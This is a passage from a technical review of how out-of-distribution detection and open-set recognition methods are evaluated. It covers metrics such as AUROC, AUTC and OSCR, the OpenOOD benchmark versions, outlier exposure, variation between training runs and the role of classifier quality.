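In this formula, f(x) is 1 if the detector accepts input x and 0 if it rejects it. The risk is therefore the share of OOD inputs accepted, divided by the sum of that share and the share of ID inputs accepted. In the ten-input example, a threshold of 0.3 accepts 60% of the OOD inputs and all the ID inputs, so the risk is 0.6 / (0.6 + 1), or 37.5%. At a threshold of 0.6, it is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8), or 20%.

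This version is easier to estimate because it requires only test images, not the volume of a region in a high-dimensional space. But it measures risk against one OOD distribution, so its value depends on the choice of dataset.

Zhang and colleagues state the goal of OOD detection as minimizing this risk, but they don't report it in their results. They explain that detection is binary classification, which researchers more often evaluate with established metrics such as AUROC. They add that the classifier's own task also matters.

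Another reason may be that this risk does not count rejected ID inputs. Among the ten inputs, a threshold of 0.9 accepts one ID input and no OOD inputs, so its risk is zero even though it rejects four of the five ID inputs. Scheirer and colleagues guarded against this with a term for errors on the training data, but the version 1.5 definition omits that term. AUROC avoids the problem because it counts both kinds of error. AUPR with ID as the positive class is closer to the original idea because, when the two classes are the same size, its precision at each threshold equals one minus the risk.

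Open space risk remains useful as a design principle. Bahavan, Xia and colleagues (2026) use it in *SmoothOperator* to justify training a network so that each known class fills a compact region of the feature space and leaves the rest for unknowns. They too evaluate the network with AUROC and other standard measures.

### The threshold that AUROC hides

A deployed detector needs a threshold, and AUROC doesn't supply one. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) points out that a perfect AUROC means only that at least one threshold separates the test inputs without error. If all ID scores lie above 0.51 and all OOD scores below 0.50, a small mistake in setting the threshold could make the detector misclassify many inputs.

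They also object that researchers evaluate each OOD dataset separately. A detector can then have a high AUROC on every dataset even if each dataset needs a different threshold, but a deployed system must use the same threshold for all inputs.

To show the effect, they compared ODIN with SNGP, a network designed to preserve distances between inputs, using CIFAR-10 as ID data. The table gives the share of OOD images that each detector missed when it flagged 5% of the ID images. It also includes AUTC, a measure they propose (lower is better).

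| Detector | OOD dataset | AUROC | OOD images missed | AUTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | TinyImageNet | 99.1% | 4.3% | 33.6% |
| ODIN | LSUN | 97.9% | 11.4% | 35.2% |
| ODIN | House numbers | 89.9% | 50.9% | 40.4% |
| SNGP | TinyImageNet | 97.4% | 14.1% | 26.4% |
| SNGP | LSUN | 99.1% | 5.0% | 16.1% |
| SNGP | House numbers | 99.1% | 5.0% | 18.3% |

ODIN missed half of the house numbers despite an AUROC of almost 90% on them. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also tried a threshold at which ODIN missed OOD images from CIFAR-100 at the same rate as it flagged familiar images. At that threshold, it missed 17% of the house numbers and flagged almost 20% of the familiar images.

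AUTC, the area under the threshold curve, rewards a wide gap between the scores of ID and OOD inputs. It requires scores between 0 and 1, with higher values for less familiar inputs. For every possible threshold, it takes the share of ID inputs flagged (FPR) and the share of OOD inputs missed (FNR), and averages the areas under the two curves:

AUTC = (area under FPR + area under FNR) / 2

The area under the FPR curve equals the average score of the ID inputs, and the area under the FNR curve equals one minus the average score of the OOD inputs. AUTC therefore depends only on the difference between these two averages. In the ten-input example, the average familiarity scores are 0.66 and 0.41, so AUTC is (1 − 0.25) / 2, or 37.5%.

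This makes AUTC a doubtful basis for comparing detectors. If the detector divided all ten familiarity scores by 10, a user could divide the threshold by 10 and get the same decisions, but AUTC would rise to 48.8%, close to the 50% of a random detector. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) had already argued that a good measure should not change under any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores. It showed that squaring an ensemble's probabilities made the ensemble look better on a plot of accuracy against confidence.

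The comparison of ODIN and SNGP has the same problem. On TinyImageNet, ODIN had the higher AUROC and missed far fewer images at the same false alarm rate, yet SNGP had the better AUTC. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that AUTC is sensitive to rescaling and leave open whether wider gaps make a detector more robust.

They also recommend, more convincingly, that researchers choose one threshold, using either ID data or a separate set of OOD images, and report both error rates at that threshold for every test dataset.

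The main argument for threshold-free measures is that a benchmark's users differ in how much a false alarm or a missed input harms them. *STOOD-X methodology* (2025) describes AUROC as the standard metric on the OpenOOD leaderboard and credits it with avoiding bias from any particular threshold. Results at a fixed operating point can be sensitive to a single input. If the ten-input detector had to keep only four of the five ID inputs, the share of OOD inputs accepted would fall from 60% to 20%, because one ID input has an unusually low score.

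AUROC is a reasonable first comparison when nobody has specified an application. But it also counts thresholds that flag half of familiar inputs, which few users would choose.

### Classifying and rejecting together

AUROC also ignores whether the classifier names the accepted inputs correctly. Dhamija and colleagues address this with the open-set classification rate (OSCR), which they adapted from a curve used in face recognition. For each threshold θ, it combines two rates:

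CCR(θ) = known inputs with the correct class and a score of at least θ / all known inputs

FPR(θ) = unknown inputs with a score of at least θ / all unknown inputs

CCR stands for correct classification rate. At the lowest threshold, it equals the classifier's ordinary accuracy.

Accuracy and AUROC together do not determine the CCR. Suppose the classifier gets one of the five ID inputs wrong, so its accuracy is 80%. If it misclassifies the input scored 0.3, a threshold of 0.6 rejects that input anyway, and the CCR is 80%. If it misclassifies the input scored 0.7 instead, the CCR at the same threshold is 60%. Accuracy, AUROC and the share of OOD inputs accepted are the same in both cases.

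The curve is most informative where few unknown inputs are accepted. Dhamija and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on characters from the Devanagari script. With a threshold that accepted 10% of the characters, the network accepted and correctly classified 90.1% of the digits. With a threshold that accepted 1%, that figure fell to 7.8%. A second network, trained to give uniform probabilities on a set of handwritten letters, reached 97.9% and 95.8% at the same two acceptance rates. The difference between the networks was 8 points when 10% of the characters were accepted and 88 points when 1% were.

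*Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) shows that AUROC and OSCR can favor different methods. It compares 15 combinations of training and scoring methods on three tests built from ImageNet. In one test, the known classes are dog breeds and the unknown classes include vehicles and food. The table compares two scores from this test, both computed on a network with ordinary training.

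| Measure | Largest logit | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 96.9% | 92.0% |
| CCR when 10% of unknowns pass | 65.6% | 61.6% |
| CCR when 1% of unknowns pass | 50.3% | 55.4% |
| CCR when 0.1% of unknowns pass | 14.2% | 27.9% |

The largest logit gave the highest AUROC in all three tests, but OpenMax is the better choice in these tests for a user who can tolerate very few unknown inputs. The paper concludes that researchers should not use AUROC for open-set recognition. That goes too far if the question is only how well a score separates known from unknown inputs, but it is a fair warning to anyone choosing a complete system. Outlier-aware accuracy also combines the two tasks, while error at a given coverage includes wrong answers of any kind.

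Researchers often reduce the OSCR curve to a single area as well. *OpenAUC* (2022) argues for a single number because developers can then train a model to improve the whole curve. In the example with one misclassified input, the area is 68% if the mistake is at 0.3 and 60% if it is at 0.7, so it captures the difference that AUROC misses. *GHOST* also reports the area but cautions that it has many of AUROC's problems, because it combines all possible thresholds, which real systems don't do.

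*GHOST* also computes the CCR for each class, using the same threshold for all of them, and reports how much the classes differ. The differences grow as the threshold rejects more unknown inputs, so a good average can hide classes that the system almost always rejects or gets wrong.

*Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement* (Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2024) proposes operational open-set accuracy, a measure that makes the choice of threshold part of the test. Researchers must predict a threshold from a validation set of known inputs and a surrogate set of unknown ones, then keep it for the final evaluation. This is closer to what a developer has to do, but the result depends on how well the surrogate inputs represent the unknown inputs in the test. A poor match can lead to many false alarms, as it did for ODIN with a threshold chosen on CIFAR-100.

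For a system that acts over time, the delay before an alarm matters too. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tests detectors on agents trained by reinforcement learning and measures AUROC, FPR@95 and detection delay. The same few detectors did best on all three measures for simple anomalies, but the results diverged for harder ones, such as changes in how the environment responds to the agent. Some detectors ranked normal and anomalous moments well but were slow to cross the alarm threshold. *OOD-RL-Bench* therefore advises developers to decide whether ranking, false alarms or speed matters most before they choose a detector.

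## Tuning, outlier data and repeated runs

Many detectors have settings that someone must choose before a test, such as ODIN's temperature, the cap in ReAct or the number of neighbours in KNN. A researcher who picks the setting with the best AUROC on the test images uses information that a deployed system would not have, so the published score is too high.

Part of the excess is due to chance. Suppose five settings all have a true AUROC of 90%, and chance shifts each measured value with a standard deviation of one point. The highest of the five measured values will average about 91.2%. The chosen setting may also work well only on the unfamiliar images in that test. A temperature that works well on house numbers may do poorly on faces, and a user can't know which kind of image the model will receive.

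Zhang and colleagues list ODIN, the Mahalanobis score and OpenGAN among the methods that were tuned on test data in their original papers. OpenGAN trains one network to imitate the classifier's features and another, which becomes the detector, to tell real features from imitations. According to Wang and colleagues, its developers used real open-set images to choose which trained model to keep. In OpenOOD v1.5, which does not allow this, OpenGAN averaged 54% on near-OOD and 55% on far-OOD data with CIFAR-10, barely above chance. This restriction may explain the poor result, but Zhang and colleagues did not check whether it does.

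### Separate images for tuning and training

Version 1.5 sets aside ID and OOD validation images. The software tries each setting on them and uses the one with the highest AUROC for the final test. Methods that train a network also use these images to choose a checkpoint, a copy of the network saved during training.

For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the validation set has 1,000 images from the ID test set and 1,000 from 20 TinyImageNet classes. For ImageNet-1K, it has 5,000 ID images and 1,763 from OpenImage-O.

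Methods such as outlier exposure (OE), which train on unfamiliar images, need a third collection of images. For the CIFAR benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues started with ImageNet's 1,000 classes and removed the 200 that appear in TinyImageNet, so that no method could train on classes from the OOD test. They then used WordNet to remove another 203 classes related to CIFAR, because the network would otherwise learn to treat some familiar objects as outliers. The remaining 597 classes form TIN-597. For ImageNet-200, the outliers come from the other 800 ImageNet classes, called ImageNet-800. ImageNet-1K has no outlier training set.

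The OOD images for training, validation and testing must have no classes in common, but they can come from the same source. TinyImageNet and OpenImage-O each supply both validation and test images, so tuning can favor a detector that reacts to the style or processing of one test dataset.

The labels may not keep the classes fully apart either. Bitterwolf and colleagues found objects from ImageNet's 1,000 classes in 41.6% of SSB-hard images. If these objects are spread evenly over the classes, four fifths of them belong to ImageNet-800. About a third of SSB-hard images would then show objects from classes that OE uses as outliers on the ImageNet-200 benchmark.

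### The same methods in two versions

Some results changed greatly between the two versions of OpenOOD. The table shows the main cases and, for comparison, several results that barely changed. All values are AUROC in percent, with near-OOD first and far-OOD second.

| Method | ID dataset | Version 1 | Version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OE | CIFAR-10 | 76.4 / 75.2 | 94.8 / 96.0 |
| Softmax score | CIFAR-10 | 86.9 / 89.6 | 88.0 / 90.7 |
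| KNN | CIFAR-10 | 90.5 / 92.8 | 90.6 / 93.0 |
| OE | CIFAR-100 | 63.7 / 71.0 | 88.3 / 81.4 |
| Energy score | CIFAR-100 | 71.3 / 68.0 | 80.9 / 79.8 |
| Softmax score | CIFAR-100 | 80.1 / 77.6 | 80.3 / 77.8 |
| KNN | ImageNet-1K | 80.8 / 98.0 | 71.1 / 90.2 |
| Softmax score | ImageNet-1K | 69.3 / 86.2 | 76.0 / 85.2 |

OE gained between 10 and 25 points on the CIFAR benchmarks, while the softmax score gained about one point at most, so easier test images or a better ordinary classifier can't explain most of OE's gain. Chance is also unlikely to explain it, since OE's near-OOD scores in version 1.5 had a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on CIFAR-100.

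The outlier data did change after the first version, in which Yang and colleagues used the whole TinyImageNet training set even though TinyImageNet also supplied near-OOD test images. OE could therefore train on the same classes it later had to detect. Zhang and colleagues write that this turned the task into trivial supervised classification. That should have inflated OE's results, but OE did much worse than the softmax score.

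A likely reason is that TinyImageNet also contains CIFAR classes. Yang and colleagues had removed about 12% of its test images for the CIFAR-10 benchmark and 25% for CIFAR-100 because those images showed ID classes, but they describe the outlier training images as "not purely OOD". If the training set has the same mix, about a quarter of the outliers for CIFAR-100 showed ID classes. The network would then have been trained to classify a bus correctly in CIFAR-100 but to assign equal probabilities to all 100 classes when a bus appeared in the outlier data.

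The accuracy figures fit this explanation. With OE, the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 51.4% in the first version and 76.8% in version 1.5. The results for UDG, which uses clustering to filter ID images out of the outliers, also fit it. With CIFAR-10, UDG reached 91.9% on near-OOD data in the first version and 89.9% in version 1.5, so it did not benefit from the cleaner outliers.

Familiar classes among the outliers don't obviously explain the results of MCD, the remaining outlier method in the first version. MCD trains two classification heads to disagree on outliers. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was normal, at 77.8%, but its near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 25.7%, so it usually ranked unfamiliar images as more familiar than ID ones. In version 1.5, the AUROC was 91.0%.

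Training settings may also have mattered. Yang and colleagues say they had not tuned OE and MCD for these outliers, whereas Zhang and colleagues used the official settings where they could. Neither paper reports results for OE trained on the old outliers without the CIFAR classes, a comparison that would show how much each factor contributed.

Yang and colleagues concluded that extra data "seems not necessary", but called for more work on how to choose outliers. They based this conclusion on a comparison of UDG, their best outlier method, with KNN, which needs no outliers. UDG was slightly ahead on both groups of OOD data with CIFAR-10, but behind on both with CIFAR-100. Because of the faults in the outliers, the comparison is little evidence of what a well-chosen set could do.

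In version 1.5, OE had the highest near-OOD AUROC in the main table on both CIFAR benchmarks. On far-OOD data, methods that don't use outlier data did better. LogitNorm beat OE by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10, and G-ODIN, a variant of ODIN that requires training, beat it by about four points on CIFAR-100.

Zhang and colleagues attribute OE's near-OOD result on CIFAR-100 to the similarity between TIN-597 and TinyImageNet, one of the two near-OOD datasets. The 88.3% average could come from a perfect score on TinyImageNet and only 76.6% on CIFAR-10, the other dataset, so it is not evidence that OE helps with unfamiliar images in general.

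The energy score's gain on CIFAR-100 is harder to explain. In the first version, the largest logit reached 81.0% on near-OOD data, almost ten points more than the energy score, although the two scores are usually close. They tied at 82.7% on the open-set test that splits CIFAR-100 in half. In version 1.5, they were almost equal on the full dataset.

The near-OOD datasets for CIFAR-100 were nearly the same in both versions, and the softmax score hardly changed, so neither the data nor the classifier is a likely cause. Yang and colleagues chose settings by validation AUROC, which should have ruled out a very high temperature. Such a temperature could have spoiled the energy score by making it rank images by their average logit instead of mainly by the largest. A coding error is also possible, since Zhang and colleagues say that version 1.5 fixed implementation bugs, though they don't connect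 any of these to the energy score.

KNN's drop on ImageNet most likely comes from the new test images, since Textures was the only dataset that stayed in the same group. KNN scored almost the same on CIFAR-10 in both versions, so its implementation probably didn't get worse. A different number of neighbours or different network weights could still explain part of the drop.

Between the first version and version 1.5, the softmax score's result on near-OOD data rose by almost seven points, so the new test images were not simply harder. KNN went from 11.5 points ahead of the softmax score to about five points behind. One possible reason is that the old near-OOD group included ImageNet-O, whose images were selected because a ResNet-50's softmax score failed on them. SSB-hard also comes from the same larger collection as ImageNet, so KNN may have fewer differences in appearance to detect. KNN's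 two near-OOD scores come from different tests, so they do not show that the method got worse.

### Why outlier exposure succeeds on small tests

Wang and colleagues found that outlier exposure (OE) excelled on small datasets but often hurt detection on larger ones. With CIFAR-10 as in-distribution data and 300,000 random images as outliers, OE raised the softmax score's average AUROC on six OOD datasets from 93.4% to 98.6%.

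They then trained larger networks with outliers from either Places (scene photographs) or YFCC15M (about 15 million images). The table shows the AUROC of the largest logit on the harder half of each test, where the unfamiliar classes most resemble the known ones.

| Known classes | Ordinary training | OE with Places | OE with YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 75.1% | 75.6% | 72.6% |
| Bird species | 79.3% | 73.8% | 70.3% |
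| Car models | 82.2% | 78.7% | 71.3% |
| Aircraft models | 82.6% | 79.2% | 66.6% |

On ImageNet, OE with Places did slightly better than ordinary training, but it did worse on the other three datasets. OE with YFCC15M did worse on all four, so using more outlier data was not enough to improve on ordinary training.

To explain the difference, Wang and colleagues measured how close the outliers were to the OOD test images. They took the feature vector of each image, scaled to length one, and computed the average distance from each test image to its K nearest outliers:

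D = average over OOD test images of [(1/K) Σ distance to the k-th nearest outlier]

They also used a kernel method that compares the two sets of features as whole distributions. By both measures, OE did better when the outliers were closer to the OOD test images. When they looked up the training images nearest to individual test images, the matches came from the outliers on the small tests, but not consistently on the large ones.

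The pattern suggests that OE does well on the small tests because it has already trained on similar images. The correlation is limited evidence on its own because the test datasets also differ in difficulty. A more direct comparison kept CIFAR-10 as ID data but replaced the 300,000 images with YFCC15M, which did not improve on the original result.

OE can still fail when the outliers are close to the test images. It failed in the first version of OpenOOD, where the outliers came from the same dataset as some of the test images, probably because the outliers also resembled the ID images. The distance D doesn't measure that resemblance. A useful outlier set should resemble the inputs the detector will receive without including the known classes, but a developer often can't know those inputs in advance.

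*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports similar limits. OE helped on most tests with new classes but not on MNIST, probably because handwritten digits look so different from ordinary photographs. OE also lowered classification accuracy by more than 10% when the appearance of known classes changed. Training a network to be uncertain about a wide range of images can therefore make it worse at recognizing a familiar object in an unusual form.

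*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tried outliers from the same source as the ID images, using 100 ImageNet classes as ID data and 800 others as outliers. OE had an AUROC of 85.8% and an FPR@95 of 69.2%. RecOE, the paper's own variant, had a worse AUROC (80.8%) but a better FPR@95 (63.6%). The comparison has no network trained without outliers, so it does not show whether OE helped.

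The paper also trains with outliers from ImageNet-21K-P, a version of the larger ImageNet collection. SSB-hard comes from the same collection, so anyone who trains with these outliers and tests on SSB-hard would first have to remove the SSB-hard classes from the outliers.

### How much results vary between runs

Two networks trained in the same way can differ because training starts from random weights and presents the images in a random order. A random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, determines both. Yang and colleagues had only enough computing power to run each method once, so their results don't measure this variation.

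In version 1.5, the variation between the three runs depended heavily on the method. On near-OOD data with CIFAR-10, the standard deviation was about 0.2 points for the softmax score and KNN, but 2.4 for the Mahalanobis score and 7.7 for OpenGAN. On far-OOD data, OpenGAN's standard deviation was 15.5 points. Its average score of 55% over three runs therefore has a standard error of about nine points and is not clearly different from chance.

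These standard deviations can also make the difference between two methods look less reliable than it is. The post-hoc methods all have the same average accuracy and the same spread in accuracy, which suggests they ran on the same three classifiers. One method could then beat another on every classifier even if the error ranges around their averages overlap. Results for each classifier would show this better than separate averages.

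The ImageNet-1K results come from single runs. On near-OOD data, ReAct scored 77.4% and the relative Mahalanobis score 77.0%. ReAct's standard deviation on ImageNet-200 was about one point. If it varies as much on ImageNet-1K, a 0.4-point lead is too small to show that ReAct is better. Rankings based on gaps this small could change with a different set of network weights.

Detection performance can vary between training runs even when accuracy barely changes. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) retrained its full system with five seeds. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.13 points, while the average AUROC ranged from 92.1% to 94.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.85. Variation also differs by dataset. Over five seeds, *DUO* (2026), a detector based on image-generating diffusion models, had a standard deviation of 0.4 points with CIFAR-10 as ID data and 1.7 with CIFAR-100.

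Rerunning only the detector can miss most of this variation. *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025) tested a detector whose own starting weights are random, using five seeds on each of the three classifiers that OpenOOD supplies for CIFAR-10. The detector's randomness caused only about a tenth as much variation as the rest of the experiment, so a researcher would learn more from training more classifiers than from rerunning the detector.

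Some researchers still rely on one seed to save computing time. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), which studies uncertainty estimates for language models, justifies this by averaging its results over datasets. In one setting, the standard deviation of a method's score was 0.10 on a single dataset and 0.05 for the average over three, roughly the drop expected if the errors were independent. The smaller deviation supports comparing averages, but a claim about any one dataset would still need more runs.

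*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) uses five seeds for each combination of network and training method. It compares 22 detection scores by rank and tests whether the differences are statistically significant, which makes more sense than choosing the best one based on a difference of a tenth of a point.

Choosing a checkpoint can leak test information even if a researcher fixes every other setting in advance. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) studies this in anomaly detection on graphs. It compares each network's final state with the checkpoint that scores best on the test labels, a checkpoint that a real user could not identify. It then takes the best stopping point from one seed and applies it to another. If the gain carries over, stopping at that point is useful in general. Otherwise, the gain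 may be luck or a real advantage specific to that run.

Wang and colleagues also tested sensitivity to settings by averaging the results for ODIN and ReAct over five settings instead of five seeds. Both methods were less stable than the largest logit and the energy score. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ODIN and ReAct, because a developer with good validation data would not pick a setting at random. But the best cap for ReAct differed between OOD datasets, so validation images would help only if they resembled the images the detector later received.

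The way a network is trained can affect out-of-distribution detection even when its architecture and data stay the same. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 post-hoc methods on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different techniques, such as blended images or longer schedules. Many detectors worked best with the original training and got worse with newer techniques that raised the network's accuracy. ReAct got markedly worse, while Gram, which looks for unusual patterns in several layers, hardly changed.

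Krumpl and colleagues found that strong regularization, such as Mixup and CutMix, narrows the range of the largest logits, so ID and OOD images overlap more. *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out of distribution Detection* (2025) also traces poor detection to training, in networks from torchvision, the library that supplied OpenOOD's ImageNet classifiers. It offers a correction that requires no retraining. Repeating the original training with new seeds would not have revealed this problem, because every run would have used the same techniques.

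## What comparisons across the fields found

In the first version of OpenOOD, Yang and colleagues ran methods from anomaly detection, open-set recognition, OOD detection and uncertainty estimation on shared tests, but ran each method only once. Judging by the variation between runs in version 1.5, gaps of ten points in these results are probably real for most methods, but gaps of half a point may be due to chance.

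### Anomaly detectors on unfamiliar classes

The table shows how the four anomaly detectors did on their own benchmark, MVTec-AD, and on tests of new classes, where they had to treat all known classes as one. The last row gives results for the softmax score for comparison. All values are AUROC in percent, with near-OOD first and far-OOD second.

| Method | MVTec-AD | Average of four open-set tests | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
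|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 90.8 | 50.9 | 56.4 / 58.9 | 53.5 / 49.1 |
| CutPaste | 91.2 | 63.3 | 80.3 / 83.2 | 71.7 / 83.3 |
| DRAEM | 97.0 | 67.2 | 77.3 / 83.3 | 72.7 / 85.4 |
| PatchCore | 98.0 | Over 48 hours | Over 48 hours | Over 48 hours |
| Softmax score | Cannot run | 83.9 | 86.9 / 89.6 | 80.1 / 77.6 |

Results on MVTec-AD poorly predicted results on the other tests. Deep SVDD and CutPaste were 0.4 points apart on MVTec-AD, but 24 points apart on near-OOD data with CIFAR-10. Deep SVDD performed close to chance on every test of new classes.

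CutPaste and DRAEM did better on far-OOD data than on near-OOD data, by about 12 points on CIFAR-100 and 3 to 6 points on CIFAR-10. DRAEM's results on handwritten digits suggest that it reacts mainly to appearance. When it was trained on six digits and had to detect the other four, its AUROC was 57.7%. With all ten digits as ID data, its AUROC was 79.3% against letters and clothing in a similar style, and 99.1% against textures and photographs.

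Yang and colleagues conclude that some anomaly detectors are good at far-OOD detection. This holds on CIFAR-100, where DRAEM beat the softmax score by almost eight points and beat every OOD score that needs no retraining. On CIFAR-10, DRAEM was six points behind the softmax score, though the far-OOD images were nearly the same.

The difference comes mostly from the softmax score, whose performance fell by 12 points when the ID data changed from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, while DRAEM's rose by two. A likely reason is that a classifier with 100 classes makes less confident predictions on ID images, whereas DRAEM does not use the class labels. An anomaly detector may help detect images that are plainly different from the ID data when the classification task is hard.

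DRAEM also beat the softmax score, by 75.1% to 73.0%, on an open-set test in which the detector learns 20 TinyImageNet classes and has to reject the other 180. The known and unknown images come from the same dataset, so a difference in style can't easily explain the result. Only repeated runs could show whether it is reliable.

### Ensembles and augmented training images

Yang and colleagues call data augmentation the most effective type of method. Their main evidence is PixMix, which had the highest AUROC on near-OOD data with CIFAR-10, at 93.1%. On CIFAR-100, however, PixMix scored 79.6%, slightly below the softmax score's 80.1%. A deep ensemble, which doesn't depend on augmentation, had the best result there, at 82.7%. It also had the highest average on the open-set tests, at 86.1%, compared with 84.1% for PixMix.

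The results for the other two augmentation methods, Mixup and CutMix, support the claim even less. Their open-set averages were 83.7% and 82.4%, both below the softmax score's 83.9%. On near-OOD data with CIFAR-10, one was slightly above the softmax score and the other slightly below.

The averages in the results table make augmentation look better than it was, because each average covers only the benchmarks on which a method has a result. Most scores that need no retraining have results on ImageNet, where near-OOD results were low. The augmentation methods and ensembles have results only on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Outlier exposure and the other methods that train on outliers have results only on the two CIFAR benchmarks. Yang and colleagues mark the comparable averages with background colors, which are easy to miss. The next table gives recalculated averages.

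| Method | Published near-OOD average | Near-OOD average without ImageNet | Far-OOD average without ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 81.9% | 86.2% | 88.6% |
| KNN | 86.9% | 89.0% | 90.6% |
| PixMix | 88.8% | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| Deep ensemble | 89.8% | 89.8% | 91.1% |

In the published averages, PixMix leads KNN by about two points on near-OOD data. When the methods are compared on the same three benchmarks, KNN is slightly ahead, and the ensemble's lead over the softmax score shrinks from eight points to less than four. PixMix keeps a clear lead only on far-OOD data.

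These results support the claim that PixMix is good at detecting images that differ plainly from the training data, but not that augmentation is the best approach overall. However, the comparison understates what augmentation could contribute, because it includes only one result for each training method. Yang and colleagues point out that a specially trained network can usually be combined with a different detection score.

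### Open-set methods and OOD methods on each other's tests

Yang and colleagues say that methods that do well on open-set tests tend to do well on near-OOD data. In their results for the 13 methods that need no retraining, the open-set average has a correlation of about 0.86 with the near-OOD average, but only about 0.45 with the far-OOD average.

The Mahalanobis score, for example, averaged 87.7% on far-OOD data, about the same as the softmax score, but only 62.6% on the open-set tests. The correlation between open-set and near-OOD results is partly to be expected, because some tests in both groups use the same known images, such as CIFAR-10.

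Methods from open-set recognition had no advantage on open-set tests. OpenMax averaged 80.6%, three points below the softmax score, while KNN, an OOD method, reached 85.5%. ARPL, another open-set recognition method, has no open-set results in this comparison.

Wang and colleagues made a more systematic comparison in 2024. They trained a ResNet-18 in three ways: ordinary training, outlier exposure, and ARPL+CS, a version of ARPL that also generates "confusing samples" to stand in for unknown classes. They tested each network with a range of detection scores and averaged the results over five runs.

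The OOD tests used all of CIFAR-10 as ID data and six other datasets as OOD data: house numbers, textures, and scenes from Places365, iSUN and two versions of LSUN. Two of the four open-set tests used splits of CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. In the other two, CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, the network learned four CIFAR-10 classes and had to reject 10 or 50 classes from CIFAR-100. The table shows some of the average AUROCs.

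| Training | Score | Six OOD tests | Four open-set tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Softmax | 93.4% | 88.9% |
| Ordinary | Largest logit | 94.4% | 90.3% |
| Ordinary | Energy | 94.5% | 90.3% |
| Ordinary | G-ODIN | 97.2% | 86.2% |
| ARPL+CS | Softmax | 93.1% | 91.3% |
| ARPL+CS | Largest logit | 95.0% | 92.3% |
| Outlier exposure | Largest logit | 98.6% | 93.6% |

Wang and colleagues report a strong correlation between performance on the two kinds of test, which they show in a plot without giving a coefficient. Ten scores have results on all the datasets with ordinary training, and the correlation between their averages on the two kinds of test is about 0.8. Much of this comes from SHE, a score that compares an image's features with those of the training images in each class. SHE was the worst of the ten on both kinds of test, and without it the correlation is about 0.4.

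A score that does badly on one kind of test is therefore likely to do badly on the other, but the correlation helps less in choosing among the better scores. G-ODIN had the best OOD average with ordinary training but was almost three points behind the softmax score on the open-set tests.

ARPL+CS transferred well from open-set recognition to OOD detection when the largest logit was used as the score. However, the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.0%, compared with 95.5% for ordinary training. A training method and a score that each work well alone may also work badly together. For example, ODIN's open-set average fell from 83.1% with ordinary training to 66.9% with ARPL+CS.

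The largest logit and the energy score, both of which depend on the length of the feature vector, did best overall. With ordinary training, they beat the softmax score by about one point on each kind of test. With outlier exposure, all three were practically equal on the OOD tests.

On larger images, the largest logit's advantage over the softmax score depended on the kind of shift. When Wang and colleagues tested new ImageNet and bird classes, both scores averaged 80.7%. On artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, the largest logit reached 86.7% and the softmax score 80.5%. So feature length helped more in detecting changes in appearance than in detecting new classes.

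A score that is sensitive to feature length does not always perform well. Wang and colleagues include GradNorm, which is based on the size of the network's gradients, in this group along with the largest logit and the energy score. GradNorm had an AUROC of only 54.8% on near-OOD data for CIFAR-10 in the first version of OpenOOD.

To see why some unfamiliar images are harder to detect than others, Wang and colleagues recorded the largest activation at four stages of the network. Unknown CIFAR-10 classes produced activations much like those of the known classes in the early stages and differed only in later ones. House numbers produced very different activations in the early stages, which respond to edges and textures, but some of that difference disappeared in later stages. The two fields' tests can therefore depend on different parts of a network, even though the same score often works well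 on both.

### How much a good classifier explains

The classifier may matter more than the detection method. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) argued in *Open-Set Recognition* that a network that is good at telling known classes apart is also good at noticing unknown ones. If so, some apparent progress in open-set recognition came from better-trained classifiers rather than the new methods.

"Open-Set Recognition: A Good Closed-Set Classifier Is All You Need?" first trained a small network with the softmax score, ARPL and ARPL+CS on the standard open-set tests, using five class splits for each. Accuracy on the known classes had a correlation of 0.95 with AUROC for detecting new classes. Differences between the datasets probably explain part of this correlation, because handwritten digits are easy both to classify and to separate from new digits, while TinyImageNet is hard in both respects.

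A second experiment avoided this problem by testing many networks on the same ImageNet data. The correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes close in meaning to the known ones and 0.63 for more distant classes. Among ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99 for both groups. A vision transformer did not fit the trend, but its pretraining data included some of the "unknown" classes.

Vaze and colleagues then improved the classifier by training it for longer, using stronger augmentation and a better learning-rate schedule, and adding label smoothing, which makes the training targets slightly less certain. They also replaced the softmax score with the largest logit. The table shows the effect on three of the six standard tests and on the average of all six.

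| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score, as previously published | 88.6% | 67.7% | 57.7% | 79.0% |
| Softmax score, better training | 96.0% | 90.1% | 82.7% | 92.8% |
| Largest logit, better training | 97.1% | 93.6% | 83.0% | 94.6% |
| ARPL+CS, as previously published | 96.7% | 91.0% | 78.2% | 93.0% |
| ARPL+CS, better training | 96.8% | 93.9% | 82.5% | 94.5% |

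Better training raised the softmax score's average by almost 14 points, and switching to the largest logit added less than two. With the same training, the largest logit and ARPL+CS were practically equal. Another open-set method, OSRCI, generates images of imaginary unknown classes. Its published average was about two points above the softmax score's, but it was six points behind when both used the better training.

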